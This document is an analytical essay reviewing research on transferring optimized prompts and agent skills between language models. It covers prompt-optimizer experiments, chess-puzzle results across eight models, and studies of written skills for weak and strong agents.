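In the headline result, the cheap search scored 54.6 against 47.1, an advantage of 7.5 points. But with Sonnet 5 as the reflector in both searches, tuning on Haiku was 1.4 points better. The 7.5 points are therefore a gain of 8.9 from the better reflector minus a loss of 1.4 from the cheaper source model. With Haiku as the reflector in both, tuning on Haiku was 7.6 points better.

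On HotpotQA, with Haiku as the reflector for both prompts, Haiku scored 44.8 with a prompt tuned on Nano and 52.8 with one tuned on Haiku itself. Tuning on the target did better in all three comparisons that hold the reflector fixed. The 1.4-point difference could be chance, since its standard error over three runs per search is about 0.8 points.

That leaves little support for tuning on a weaker model to get better prompts than tuning on the target would produce, but the case for doing it to save money remains strong. Haiku scored 21.3 with the baseline prompt, and the cheap search with Sonnet 5 gave it 33.3 of a possible 34.7 points at about a ninth of the cost. A firm that can afford the larger search may still want the last point or so, but it should use a strong reflector there too.

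However, Haiku had unusually large room to improve on IFBench. Its baseline score was 21.3, well below the 37.4 of the much cheaper Nano. The choice of reflector might matter less for a model with less to gain.

The same experiment also weakens one argument for the method. Oved and colleagues reason that the source model only has to rank candidate prompts, and that a cheap model can do this well enough. Nano scored 41.2 with the prompt Haiku wrote and 40.2 with the one from Sonnet 5, the stronger reflector. Sonnet's prompt did 15 points better on Haiku, so Nano's scores could not have identified it as the more portable one.

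Other evidence on ranking is mixed. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that small and large models tend to prefer the same prompt templates for answering questions and for judging whether one statement follows from another. They used a small model to choose templates for a larger one. But Chlenski and colleagues found that different models respond to the same prompt change in largely unrelated ways. Choosing among a few ready-made templates may be easier than predicting the effect of long instructions.

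### How strong does the reflector have to be?

Prompts optimized with a weak reflector can still improve another model. Oved and colleagues conclude that such prompts are not transferable, but that is true only if "transferable" means performing as well as a prompt optimized on the target model. Even the prompt optimized on Nano with Haiku as the reflector raised Haiku's IFBench score by 18 points over the baseline. Agrawal and colleagues' prompts, optimized with Qwen3-8B as the reflector, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9 points on average.

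Price is also an imperfect guide to a reflector's quality. GPT-5.5 costs more per token than Sonnet 5, but with Nano as the source and GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, Sonnet's prompts scored higher on all four tasks, and by a large margin on HoVer (55.2 against 49.8). Oved and colleagues describe the two reflectors' results as indistinguishable, which fits HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math better than HoVer.

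The benefit of a strong reflector can also depend on the optimizer. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tuned prompts for GPT-4.1 with several reflectors. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the reflector raised the average over three tasks from 68.5 to 74.3 with the paper's own method, RPT, but changed it from 71.6 to 71.2 with a rival method, Agentic Context Engineering. Both methods tuned prompts directly on the target, so these results don't show which reflector writes the most portable prompts.

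Oved and colleagues also repeated their experiment on HotpotQA and IFBench with MIPROv2 instead of GEPA. A cheap search had or tied for the best average on every target. The advantages were within the noise on HotpotQA but clearer on IFBench. This experiment has the same problem as the 48 main comparisons, because the cheap searches used a stronger model to propose instructions than the native searches did. But it does show that the savings don't depend on GEPA's way of rewriting prompts.

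### Do weak models force prompts to be clearer?

Oved and colleagues suggest why prompts optimized on a weak model should work on stronger ones. A strong executor can fill in what a vague prompt leaves out, so optimizing on one may produce vague prompts. A weak executor fails when the prompt is unclear, which leads the reflector to spell out rules and special cases. A stronger model can then follow these explicit instructions easily.

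They counted signs of explicit wording in 52 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from a cheap search and one from a search on the target:

| Measure | Median ratio, cheap to native | Pairs where the cheap search's prompt was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1.29 | 40 of 52 |
| Directives per 1,000 tokens ("must", "always", "exactly") | 1.26 | 35 of 52 |
| Prohibitions per 1,000 tokens ("never", "avoid") | 1.17 | 34 of 52 |
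| Words in capitals per 1,000 tokens | 2.80 | 36 of 48 |

Some IFBench questions, for example, require the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. In one pair of prompts, Luna's own covers this in a few sentences, while the one from Nano and GPT-5.5 has a separate list of rules for it. Luna's prompt is 1,522 tokens long and the other is 2,421.

The counts show that the two searches produce differently worded prompts, but not that explicitness makes prompts transfer. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed a prompt's explicitness to see whether its score changed. The pairs also share prompts, so the 52 pairs are not independent observations, and counting words such as "must" doesn't measure whether the instructions are useful. The reflectors also differ within each pair, and GPT-5.5 may simply write longer and stricter prompts than Luna, whichever model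 answers the questions.

The IFBench experiment with fixed reflectors gives some evidence against the explanation. If tuning on a weak model made prompts better for Haiku, the prompts tuned on Nano should have scored higher than those tuned on Haiku when the reflector was the same. They scored lower both times. Explicit wording might still help, but any benefit was smaller than that of tuning on Haiku itself.

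Overfitting could also make a native prompt worse than expected. The Luna prompt in this pair scored 94.7% on the selection examples but 64.8% on the test. It contains notes for particular selection examples, including the birthday of Draco Malfoy from *Harry Potter* and the price of a quilt. The prompt from the cheap search has six such notes and Luna's has seven, so neither prompt clearly memorized more than the other.

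In PromptBridge, Wang and colleagues tested some transfers from a weaker model to a stronger one, including Llama-3.1-70B to GPT-5 and GPT-4o to o3, and found a negative transfer gap in both of these cases. Oved and colleagues contrast their own results with PromptBridge, but inaccurately describe it as moving prompts between models of comparable ability.

Oved and colleagues do not show that prompts transfer better to more expensive models than to cheaper ones, because they never moved a prompt to a cheaper model. They did move some prompts to models that scored lower. On LiveBench-Math, Qwen3-8B scored 67.5 with the prompt that Sonnet 5 had written for it, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 61.1 with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini still did no worse with that prompt than with its own.

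### When there is nothing for the search to find

Optimizing a prompt on a cheap source model works only if that model succeeds at least sometimes. If it fails every example under every prompt, all candidates score zero, and GEPA rejects every rewrite because none raises the score. Oved and colleagues named this as a limit of their method but did not test it. The lowest baseline score among their source models was 31.7%, for Nano on HotpotQA.

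The target model also needs room to improve. On LiveBench-Math, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4 with both the baseline prompt and its own tuned prompt, and 76.9 with the prompt from the cheap search. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.5 with the baseline prompt and 61.1 with a prompt from Nano. In such cases, a small transfer gap is weak evidence of the transferred prompt's quality, since almost any reasonable prompt would have a small gap.

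Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain mathematically why some searches make no progress. Suppose an optimizer compares N prompts on one question, and that prompt *n* gets it right with probability pₙ. The optimizer estimates each probability from M attempts. The expected variance of the N measured scores is then

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average probability. The part before the plus sign is noise, because the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The part after it comes from real differences between the prompts, which are what the search needs to detect.

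For example, if two prompts succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the real difference between them contributes 0.0025 to the variance in their measured success rates. Noise contributes 0.1225/M, where M is the number of attempts per prompt. The noise is 49 times larger with one attempt per prompt, and the two are equal at 49 attempts. If the source model always fails under every prompt, more attempts won't help because all the success probabilities are zero.

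Using more questions reduces noise, but it can also shrink the real differences between prompts' average scores. If one prompt is better at geometry and another at algebra, their average scores on a mixed test may be identical. Gao and colleagues found this problem on AIME. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others, so larger sets of questions worked well.

Their method, p1, therefore trains on only the few questions where candidate prompts differ most. They used Qwen3-4B to answer the questions and a second copy of it to write prompts, and trained that second copy to produce prompts that scored well. From the 30 problems of AIME 2024, p1 chose two. These are the results on the 2025 and 2026 competitions:

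| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.03 | 54.38 |
| GEPA | 46.87 | 54.22 |
| Same training on all 30 problems | 47.24 | 54.58 |
| p1, best pair of problems | 54.01 | 62.24 |
| p1, another pair | 50.10 | 57.24 |

The best prompt from p1 also improved the performance of Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family and generation. The transfer gap is unknown because Gao and colleagues did not tune a prompt on the 30B model. This is another case in which a small model wrote a prompt that helped a larger one, although this small model had been trained to write prompts.

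Training on so few problems can lower scores. In one case, training on a single problem lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME 2025 score to 44.95. On IFBench, where the full set of 64 training questions already gave a clear signal, using only four lowered the score from 39.46 to 35.71.

p1's prompt includes an instruction to write out all thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, before answering. This may help similar models simply by making them reason at greater length. GEPA's AIME prompt includes a long note on one geometry problem from the training set, ending with "Final answer must be 23", which doesn't help any model on other problems.

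## Six prompt optimizers and eight models on chess puzzles

Unlike Oved and colleagues, Lesort and colleagues moved prompts to weaker models as well as stronger ones. Their experiment, published in October 2026, tested eight models from seven companies on chess puzzles. Chess answers are easy to check, and the puzzles are hard enough that the strongest model solved only 55% of them. The experiment cost about $800.

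### Scoring a chess puzzle

The puzzles come from Lichess, a chess website that rates each puzzle by how players do on it. Lesort and colleagues used 559 puzzles to optimize prompts and another 559 to test them. Both sets have the same mix of difficulty, with solutions of one to five moves.

The model receives the position as a line of text, along with the side to move and a list of every legal move, and must reply with one move. In one position, Black has 26 legal moves. The correct move, e8e1, takes a rook from e8 to e1 and checkmates the White king. Two White pawns block some of the king's escape squares, and a Black knight covers the rest. Under exact-match scoring, the other 25 moves are wrong, however good they are, and so is an illegal move or a badly formatted reply. This can be unfair when a position allows more than one checkmate, since only the listed move counts.

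In a longer puzzle, the model is given each position of the reference solution separately and has to find every move to solve the puzzle, which makes long puzzles very hard. If its successes were independent, a model that found each move 70% of the time would solve only about 17% of five-move puzzles (0.7⁵).

All eight models started from the same baseline prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Gemini 3.5 Flash was the reflector in every search that needed one. Lesort and colleagues ran four optimizers besides GEPA and MIPROv2. COPRO rewrites only the instructions, while BootstrapFewShot (BFS) and BootstrapRandomSearch (BRS) only add demonstrations. SIMBA compares good and bad attempts, then adds demonstrations or rules based on them. Each optimizer ran three times on each model.

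One of the models, Jev 1.13, doesn't write text. Its developer, TypeSafe, released Jev in early access in September 2026, and AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes how it can select from a list of named options. In this study, the options were the legal moves, so Jev could not make an illegal move or a formatting mistake. SIMBA needs to vary a model's temperature, which Jev doesn't allow, so the study has no result for SIMBA with Jev.

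### Which models gained from tuning

The table shows each model's baseline score and how many percentage points each optimizer added, averaged over three searches. One point is between five and six puzzles. An asterisk marks a gain that Lesort and colleagues found statistically significant, and "same" means all three searches returned the baseline prompt.

| Model | Baseline | BFS | BRS | COPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
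|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | −0.83 | −0.89 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.89 | +0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | +0.60 | +1.50* | +0.42 | +2.03* | +1.32 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | +1.01* | +1.31* | +0.65* | +1.97* | −0.24 | +0.89* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | −0.54 | −0.42 | same | +0.65 | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.30 | +1.79* | 0.00 | +0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | +6.08* | +6.91* | +2.80 | +0.71 | +6.68* | +7.57* |
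| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | −8.52 | same | −0.77 | −0.24 | −1.67 | same |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.90 | −2.98 | −1.31 | same | +0.30 | −1.97 | +0.84 |

Four of the eight models gained significantly. Flash Lite gained the most, 7.57 points or about 42 puzzles, while Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek each gained about two points. Flash Lite's best prompts removed 10% of its errors, and the best prompts for the other three removed about 2%. The weakest models failed the most puzzles, but new prompts fixed few of their failures. Most of the improvement came on puzzles rated below 2,200, and the models still failed most of the hardest ones.

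The best optimizer depended on the model. GEPA did best on four models and SIMBA on three. GEPA worked best on DeepSeek but was the worst of the six on Flash Lite, so someone who had tested only on Flash Lite would have rejected it.

No optimizer improved Luna's average score, and BFS lowered it by 8.5 points while raising Flash Lite's by 6.1. The published demonstrations show a position followed directly by the answer, which may lead a model that normally reasons at length to answer too soon. With the baseline prompt, Luna used 1,529 output tokens per move, while Flash Lite used 14. Counting Luna's tokens with and without the demonstrations would test this explanation.

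Tuning also changed the ranking. Flash Lite started more than five points behind Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. It scored 33.87%, compared with 31.72% for Luna and 32.74% for Muse Spark's best optimizer. Its lead over Muse Spark is about six puzzles, or 1.3 standard errors, so the two may be equally good. But with the baseline prompt, Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much to run as either of the other two. All three models ran on a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might have produced a different order.

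The significance tests were lenient because they were one-sided, which makes it easier for a gain to pass, and because Lesort and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Even so, twelve of the 43 combinations in which an optimizer changed the prompt showed a significant gain. If none of the changes had helped, about two would have done so by chance.

The tests also don't account for luck in which puzzles were chosen, because they compare repeated runs on the same 559 puzzles. Flash Lite's gain is large enough to hold up anyway, at about 2.8 standard errors from zero even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Qwen's gain of 11 puzzles is less certain. If, for example, its new prompt solved 21 puzzles that the old one missed and missed 10 that the old one solved, the standard error would be 5.6 puzzles, and the gain would be just under two standard errors.

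### Native gain and portability

For each source model, Lesort and colleagues took the prompt from the single search with the highest test score and ran it unchanged on the seven other models. Luna had no prompt to transfer because its best one was the baseline. That left seven source prompts and 49 transfers. The target's score rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, but its prompt was one of the least portable, lowering the scores of five of the seven other models. Jev's prompt was the only one that raised the scores of all seven other models, although Jev had gained only about two points from tuning. The increases ranged from 0.18 points (one puzzle) to 3.10.

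The 3.10-point gain was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 17.59% with Jev's prompt and 16.28% with its own best optimizer. The transfer gap is therefore positive, at 1.31 points, although Jev's baseline score was half of DeepSeek's. But the comparison slightly favours Jev, because 16.28% is an average over three GEPA searches, while Jev's prompt was the best from all its searches. Given the reported spread, DeepSeek's best GEPA prompt scored about 16.5%, which reduces the gap to about one point, or six puzzles. A more thorough search on DeepSeek might have closed it.

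Choosing the source prompts by their test scores inflates the source model's score more than the other models' scores, because a prompt can be chosen partly through luck on those particular puzzles. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to check them during the search but only 5.2 on new ones. Testing the chosen chess prompts on a third set of puzzles would have avoided this bias.

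The 49 transfers are also far from independent. Each source prompt was used in seven of them, and all the transfers to a given target share its baseline score. Muse Spark's baseline varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so an unusually low baseline could have made several transfers to it look successful. Jev's prompt accounts for seven of the 31 rises. Without it, 24 scores rose and 16 fell. Chance would produce such a split about a quarter of the time even if the transfers were independent. The results therefore give only weak evidence that a prompt taken from a random model will help more often than it harms.

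### Do prompts move more easily to stronger models?

The table above lists the models from weakest to strongest by baseline accuracy. Of the 49 transfers, 27 went to a stronger model and 22 to a weaker one. The results for Jev and Flash Lite fit the idea that prompts transfer more easily to stronger models. Jev was the second-weakest model, so six of its seven successes were on stronger ones. Flash Lite was the third-strongest, and at least three of the five models that its prompt harmed were weaker.

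However, the models that gained significantly from another model's prompt, Jev, Qwen, Haiku and DeepSeek, were all in the lower part of the ranking. The three strongest models received 17 prompts from weaker ones, and none brought a significant gain. Two of the three, Luna and Muse Spark, didn't gain significantly from their own tuning either, so they may have had little room to improve with any prompt. Haiku's gain is weaker evidence than the others. Haiku gave identical answers in every run, so Lesort and colleagues marked any rise as significant, even a rise of one puzzle.

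Lesort and colleagues report that weak models' prompts beat tuning on a stronger target in only a few cases. Those cases are counterexamples to the idea that a weak model's prompt is worthless to a strong one, but they don't show that prompts generally transfer better to stronger models.

Creative writing gives clearer evidence that prompts transfer better to larger models than to smaller ones. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) describes a search for sets of prompts that make a model's writing more varied and original. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompts found for another model kept 84% to 112% of the gains from prompts found for the model itself. On the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, prompts from the Llama and Mistral models kept only 64% to 67% of the gain in variety and 79% to 83% of the gain in originality. But the study used one dataset and one search per source model, and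 even on Qwen3-1.7B the transferred prompts kept most of the gains.

In other experiments, a model's strength or size was a poor guide to how well prompts transferred. Chlenski and colleagues found that the effect of moving a prompt between two models depended on the direction, as it did in chess. Alfageeh and colleagues moved shortened examples between models, and the one made for the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, transferred less well than the one made for a 9-billion-parameter model.

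### What the prompts contained

Lesort and colleagues used a language model to sort the text of each model's best prompts into chess advice, format rules, examples and persona. The mix depended mostly on the optimizer. GEPA wrote long chess instructions and added format rules and a persona. Its prompts averaged 2,109 to 3,626 characters on the four models where it did best. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, about 78% examples and 22% chess advice, and added no format rules.

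Jev's prompt, which helped every other model, must have come from GEPA, because the reported averages and spreads show that no other optimizer's best run on Jev could have scored as high. It therefore contained mainly written instructions. By the same reasoning, Flash Lite's prompt, which harmed most other models, came from SIMBA, BRS or MIPROv2. All three gave Flash Lite worked examples, so its prompt relied on them.

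Flash Lite's prompt may have failed on other models because few models benefit from chess examples at all, rather than because it was fitted too closely to Flash Lite. In the native results, BFS, which adds only examples, lowered the scores of GPT-4o Mini, Haiku, Luna and Muse Spark even though it had collected the examples from each model's own correct answers. If chess examples rarely help, the prompt's failure is not good evidence that examples transfer worse than advice.

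But the prompts from Qwen, Haiku and DeepSeek also came from GEPA, judging again by the reported averages and spreads. They had the same broad mix of contents as Jev's, yet none helped all seven other models, so long written advice evidently isn't enough to make a prompt transfer.

Advice and examples can also carry similar information. One of SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite consists of the baseline sentence and three solved positions, and the correct move is a check in all three. A model could learn from these to look at checks first. GEPA's reflector could write the same idea as advice, because the feedback it received after a legal but wrong move included an instruction to reconsider "forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies".

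Jev's unusual design may also explain why its prompt transferred more consistently than Qwen's. Jev can't make formatting mistakes, so a search on it can raise the score only by improving the choice of move, which is useful to any model. But only 0.6% of Qwen's replies were illegal at baseline, so nearly all the feedback from its failures was about chess too, and its prompt still transferred less consistently. Jev's prompt may just have been a good one that a search on another model could also have found. Running GEPA many more times on both Jev and Qwen would show whether Jev reliably produces more portable prompts. To separate the effects of advice and examples, researchers could give every model the advice alone, the examples alone and both together.

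### From puzzles to games

A chess puzzle always contains a strong move to find, while many positions in a game call for quiet moves that slowly improve a side's chances. Lesort and colleagues tested whether the puzzle prompts also improved play against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. For each of the three strongest models with significant puzzle gains, they compared the baseline prompt with the model's best puzzle prompt.

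Each model played from ten starting positions, three times with each prompt, and made up to ten moves per game. Stockfish measured how much worse each move was than the best available one, in hundredths of a pawn. A queen is worth about 900 of these units.

| | Flash Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per move | 56 → 53 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 7,094 → 7,030 |
| Median loss per move | 8 → 8 | 47 → 33 | 71 → 48 |
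| Games lost by checkmate, of 30 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 6 | 14 → 9 |
| Illegal or unreadable replies | 5 of 278 → 10 of 267 | 5 of 247 → 3 of 271 | 0 of 275 → 2 of 287 |

The average loss fell slightly for all three models, but not significantly for any of them. Flash Lite, which had gained 42 puzzles, played about as well as before and made more illegal moves.

This was a weak test, though. Allowing or missing a checkmate counts as a loss of many thousands of units, so a few blunders dominate the averages for DeepSeek and Qwen. Qwen's average with the baseline prompt varied by about 2,700 units between runs, which would hide any moderate improvement. The median, which is less sensitive to blunders, fell by about 30% for both models. Their combined checkmate losses also fell, from 23 games in 60 to 15, but that difference could be chance.

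The two prompts also led to different games, so they were tested on different positions. Testing both on the same set of ordinary game positions would be fairer and would need far fewer moves to detect a real improvement.

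## Written skills passed between AI agents

The chess prompts helped a model choose a single move, but an AI agent works through many steps, opening files, running commands and reacting to the results. People now write procedures, called skills, for this work and often use the same file with agents that run on different models. Many skills are already public. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from 105,586 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub to build a test of how well agents use them.

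A skill can fail on a new model in more ways than a prompt that asks for a single answer. The agent may never open the skill file, may be unable to carry out a step, or may stop halfway.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is usually a text file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts or reference documents beside it. The file begins with a name and a short description, followed by the full procedure. At the start of a task, the agent typically sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills, and it opens a skill's file if the skill looks relevant. The harness, the software around the model, supplies this list along with the agent's tools and control loop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses.

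Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMentor*, give an example for an agent that operates phone apps. Its description says that it turns off recurring alarms before a vacation, except those for essential habits and meetings. Shortened, the steps are:

1. Look up the phone password and log in.
2. Fetch every page of the alarm list.
3. Find the alarms that repeat.
4. Leave on the ones for watering plants, cleaning the house and the weekly work meeting.
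5. Turn off the others and mark the task as complete.

A strong model might fetch every page without being told, while a weak one might stop after the first and miss some alarms. Step 4 is too specific to help with many other tasks.

### Skills learned from weak and strong executors

Bao and colleagues wanted skills that fix an executor's recurring failures. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a "mentor" that finds the failures and writes the skills. The executor's weights never change, and people supply no example tasks. Each training step works like this:

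1. The mentor explores the apps and proposes eight tasks.
2. The executor and a stronger reference model attempt each task. The mentor picks the one where the executor falls furthest behind.
3. The mentor reads the executor's failed attempt and writes eight candidate skills.
4. The executor retries the task with each candidate. The best one joins the library if it raises the executor's score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

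Reinforcement learning rewards the mentor for finding tasks with large gaps and for writing skills that close them.

Bao and colleagues did this for eight executors and then gave each executor the other seven's skills. They used two benchmarks, AppWorld, with long tasks in simulated apps, and BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. These are the AppWorld results (in per cent) for the four Qwen3.5 executors, which differ in size:

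| Skills learned from | 9B | 4B | 2B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 30.0 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 24.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.3 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.6B | 41.3 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 24.3 |

The 9B model did as well with the 0.6B model's skills as with its own. But the 0.6B model gained 3.5 points from the 9B model's skills, compared with 10.7 from its own.

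The full matrix shows the same asymmetry. Ranking all eight executors by their score without skills gives 28 transfers to a stronger executor and 28 to a weaker one on each benchmark:

| Benchmark and direction | Average transferred gain | Average transfer gap | Range of transfer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, to a stronger executor | +8.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| AppWorld, to a weaker executor | +4.2 | −4.4 | −9.4 to −0.7 |
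| BFCLv3, to a stronger executor | +19.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +1.0 |
| BFCLv3, to a weaker executor | +9.0 | −8.4 | −15.0 to −1.0 |

All 112 transfers beat using no skills. Stronger executors did about as well with skills from a weaker executor as with their own. Weaker executors always did worse with skills from a stronger executor than with their own, and gained about half as much from them. This asymmetry is much clearer than it was with the chess prompts.

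Bao and colleagues explain that a strong executor fails less often, so its library leaves out procedures that a weaker executor needs. The sizes of the AppWorld libraries are consistent with this explanation. The mentor wrote 29 skills for the 9B model and 42 for the 4B model, and most of the extra skills covered how to call the apps' functions and fill in their parameters.

The selection rule in step 4 suggests another explanation. Every skill in a weak executor's library has helped that executor at least once, so a weak model can follow it. A skill that passed the test only on a strong executor may be too hard for a weak one. Removing skills from the 4B model's library until it covered only the 9B model's failures would help separate the two explanations, but Bao and colleagues didn't try this.

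The paper also reports that weaker executors benefit more from the mentor, but this depends on how the gain is measured. On AppWorld, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved by 46.6% relative to its baseline score, and Qwen3.5-9B improved by 36.7%. But Qwen3.5-9B gained more percentage points (11.0 against 9.7) and had a larger share of its errors removed (16% against 12%).

### Whose failures, and who writes

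*Work2Skill* (2026) seems to show the opposite, that skills from a strong model are better for everyone. In this study, people carried out 64 office and everyday tasks on a computer while software recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. A model then studied each recording and wrote a skill, and an executor attempted the same task with that skill. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each served as writer and as executor. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit:

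| Skill writer | GPT-5.5 as executor | Qwen3.5-9B as executor |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 74.73 | 24.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.27 | 36.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.81 | 34.11 |

Both GPT-5.5 and Qwen performed better with skills written by GPT-5.5 than with skills written by Qwen. The advantage was 9.5 points for GPT-5.5 but only 2.6 for Qwen, which fully solved nine tasks with GPT-5.5's skills and eight with its own. These results give little evidence that a weak model needs a strong one to write its skills.

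Qwen's skills raised GPT-5.5's average score by only about a point, but the number of tasks it fully solved rose from 15 to 25. The 15 may have been unusually low, since GPT-5.5 fully solved 24 tasks without any skill on altered versions of the same 64 tasks.

The two studies varied different roles, so they don't contradict each other. In SkillMentor's matrix, a Qwen3.5-4B mentor wrote all the skills, and the rows differ in which model's failures it worked from. Work2Skill varied the writer. The skills came from successful human demonstrations, and no executor tried them before the test, so the writer had no failures to work from.

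Bao and colleagues also varied the mentor with the executor fixed. On AppWorld, a Qwen3.5-4B executor scored 29.5% with an untrained Qwen3.5-4B mentor, 31.8% with Qwen3.6-Flash and 33.5% with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The mentors ranked in the same order for the other two executors and on both benchmarks. Stronger untrained mentors thus produced better skills, as in Work2Skill, although the trained 4B mentor beat them all with 35.1%.

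Together, the results suggest that a strong model should write skills based on a weak executor's failures. Similarly, a strong reflector improved prompts tuned on a cheap model. Neither study tried skills written this way on other executors.

### When an executor doesn't follow the skill

A skill may contain everything a weak model needs and still not help it. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 607 tasks, with and without human-written skills. The tasks included engineering problems, edits to office documents and requests from software developers. The harness gave the model the whole skill, so no agent could fail because it hadn't opened it.

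Over all 607 tasks, every model gained a little from the skills, with no clear difference between weak and strong models. Yang and colleagues then chose 103 tasks on which the skill helped strong models, and by at least 10 points more than it helped weak ones. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 31.1 points and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8. Choosing tasks this way guaranteed a gap between strong and weak models, so the 103 tasks are useful for studying why skills fail on weak models but not for estimating how often they fail.

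Yang and colleagues read the records of the three weak models' runs on these tasks. In 86% of the runs that still failed with the skill, the model had broken a requirement that the skill stated. They sorted the first visible failures into four kinds, and a task could have more than one:

| Kind of failure | Tasks | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 51 | The agent treats a file format as a tool, or stops after an error |
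| Following instructions | 35 | It produces a file but meets only some of the requirements |
| Keeping track of the task | 28 | It works on the skill's example instead of the user's request |
| Checking the result | 17 | The file is complete but contains a wrong answer |

In one case, Gemma had to write plans to a file. The skill described four functions for loading, generating, saving and validating plans, but none of them existed as a tool. Gemma tried to call them, worked out a plan by hand, said the plan was ready to save and stopped without writing anything to the file. A stronger model might have realized that it had to write the program itself.

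The 86% figure shows that adding more information would often not have been enough, but it is hard to interpret further because Yang and colleagues don't give the same figure for the strong models' failures. If a skill covers most of a task, almost any failed run will break one of the requirements it states, including a run that produces no file.

Strong models also fail to follow instructions in skills, though weak models may fail more often or more severely. Han, Xu and colleagues scored eight models on requirements that a model would be unlikely to meet without reading the skill. Even after opening the right file, no model met more than 64% of them, weighted by importance.

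Following a skill halfway can be worse than not having it. Han, Xu and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. When the agent scored below about 0.5 out of 1 for following the skill, it completed less of the task than it did without skills, and when it scored higher, it completed more. An agent that half-follows a skill can start using an unfamiliar tool or format and then fail to finish. But some runs may have gone wrong for an unrelated reason, which would lower both the score for following the skill and the share of the task completed.

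### Rewriting a skill for a weaker executor

Yang and colleagues turned their four kinds of failure into a fixed set of instructions for rewriting skills, which they call a meta-skill. It asks the rewriting model to:

- separate the names of callable tools from those of documents, and supply a fallback for the first likely error;
- put the user's task and the place to save the result near the top;
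- express each neglected requirement as an action, a target and a condition for being finished;
- end with a check that rereads the saved file and recomputes the answer in a second way.

The rewriting model received the task, the skill and a list of the executor's tools, but no record of any attempt. The scores on the 103 tasks, in per cent, were:

| Who rewrote the skill | Qwen3.6-flash | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B |
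|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original skill) | 52.9 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| The executor itself | 47.6 | 28.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.2 | 30.7 | 11.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.6 | 37.4 | 13.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.6 | 37.4 | 17.0 |

Kimi K3's versions of the skills raised the three weak models' scores by 5.1 to 14.1 points, but two of those models did worse with skills they had rewritten themselves.

Gemma's 14.1-point gain is probably too high. Each model had attempted each task only once with the skill and once without, so choosing tasks where weak models gained little also favoured tasks where Gemma had failed by bad luck. When Yang and colleagues reran the original skills on the same tasks, Gemma scored 10.4% instead of 2.9%. Compared with the rerun, Kimi's rewriting added 6.6 points, and the original skills barely harmed Gemma, which had scored about 11.7% without skills. The other two models scored about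 the same in the rerun as before.

A fairer test compares the meta-skill with a one-sentence request to make the skill work for all models. Kimi K3 rewrote the skills both ways, and the meta-skill's versions scored 5.1 to 6.0 points higher on each of the three executors, or about five or six tasks per executor. A difference of that size could be chance on any one executor, but it appeared on all three.

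The spreadsheet case shows that a small change can be decisive. Qwen3.6-flash had to fill a workbook with formulas and then run a script to calculate them. The original skill gave the command as "python", which didn't exist on that machine. With the one-sentence rewrite, the model got an error and stopped. The meta-skill version advised trying "python3" and included a final check against the raw data, which caught a formula that was reading the wrong columns.

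Yang and colleagues also let seven executors rewrite their own skills over five rounds, this time with the record of the last attempt and the test results. All seven finished 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with the meta-skill than without it. Most of the improvement for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of them, came from this feedback, as its score rose from 61.2% to 76.5% without the meta-skill and to 80.0% with it. Gemma's score fell from 10.4% to 9.6% without the meta-skill and rose to 14.7% with it.

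Some failures remained even when the rewritten skill was correct. Executors edited a script without rerunning it, repeated a command that had failed, or stopped before writing the file. Yang and colleagues did not test the skills rewritten for weak models on strong models, so it is unclear whether one version could work for both.

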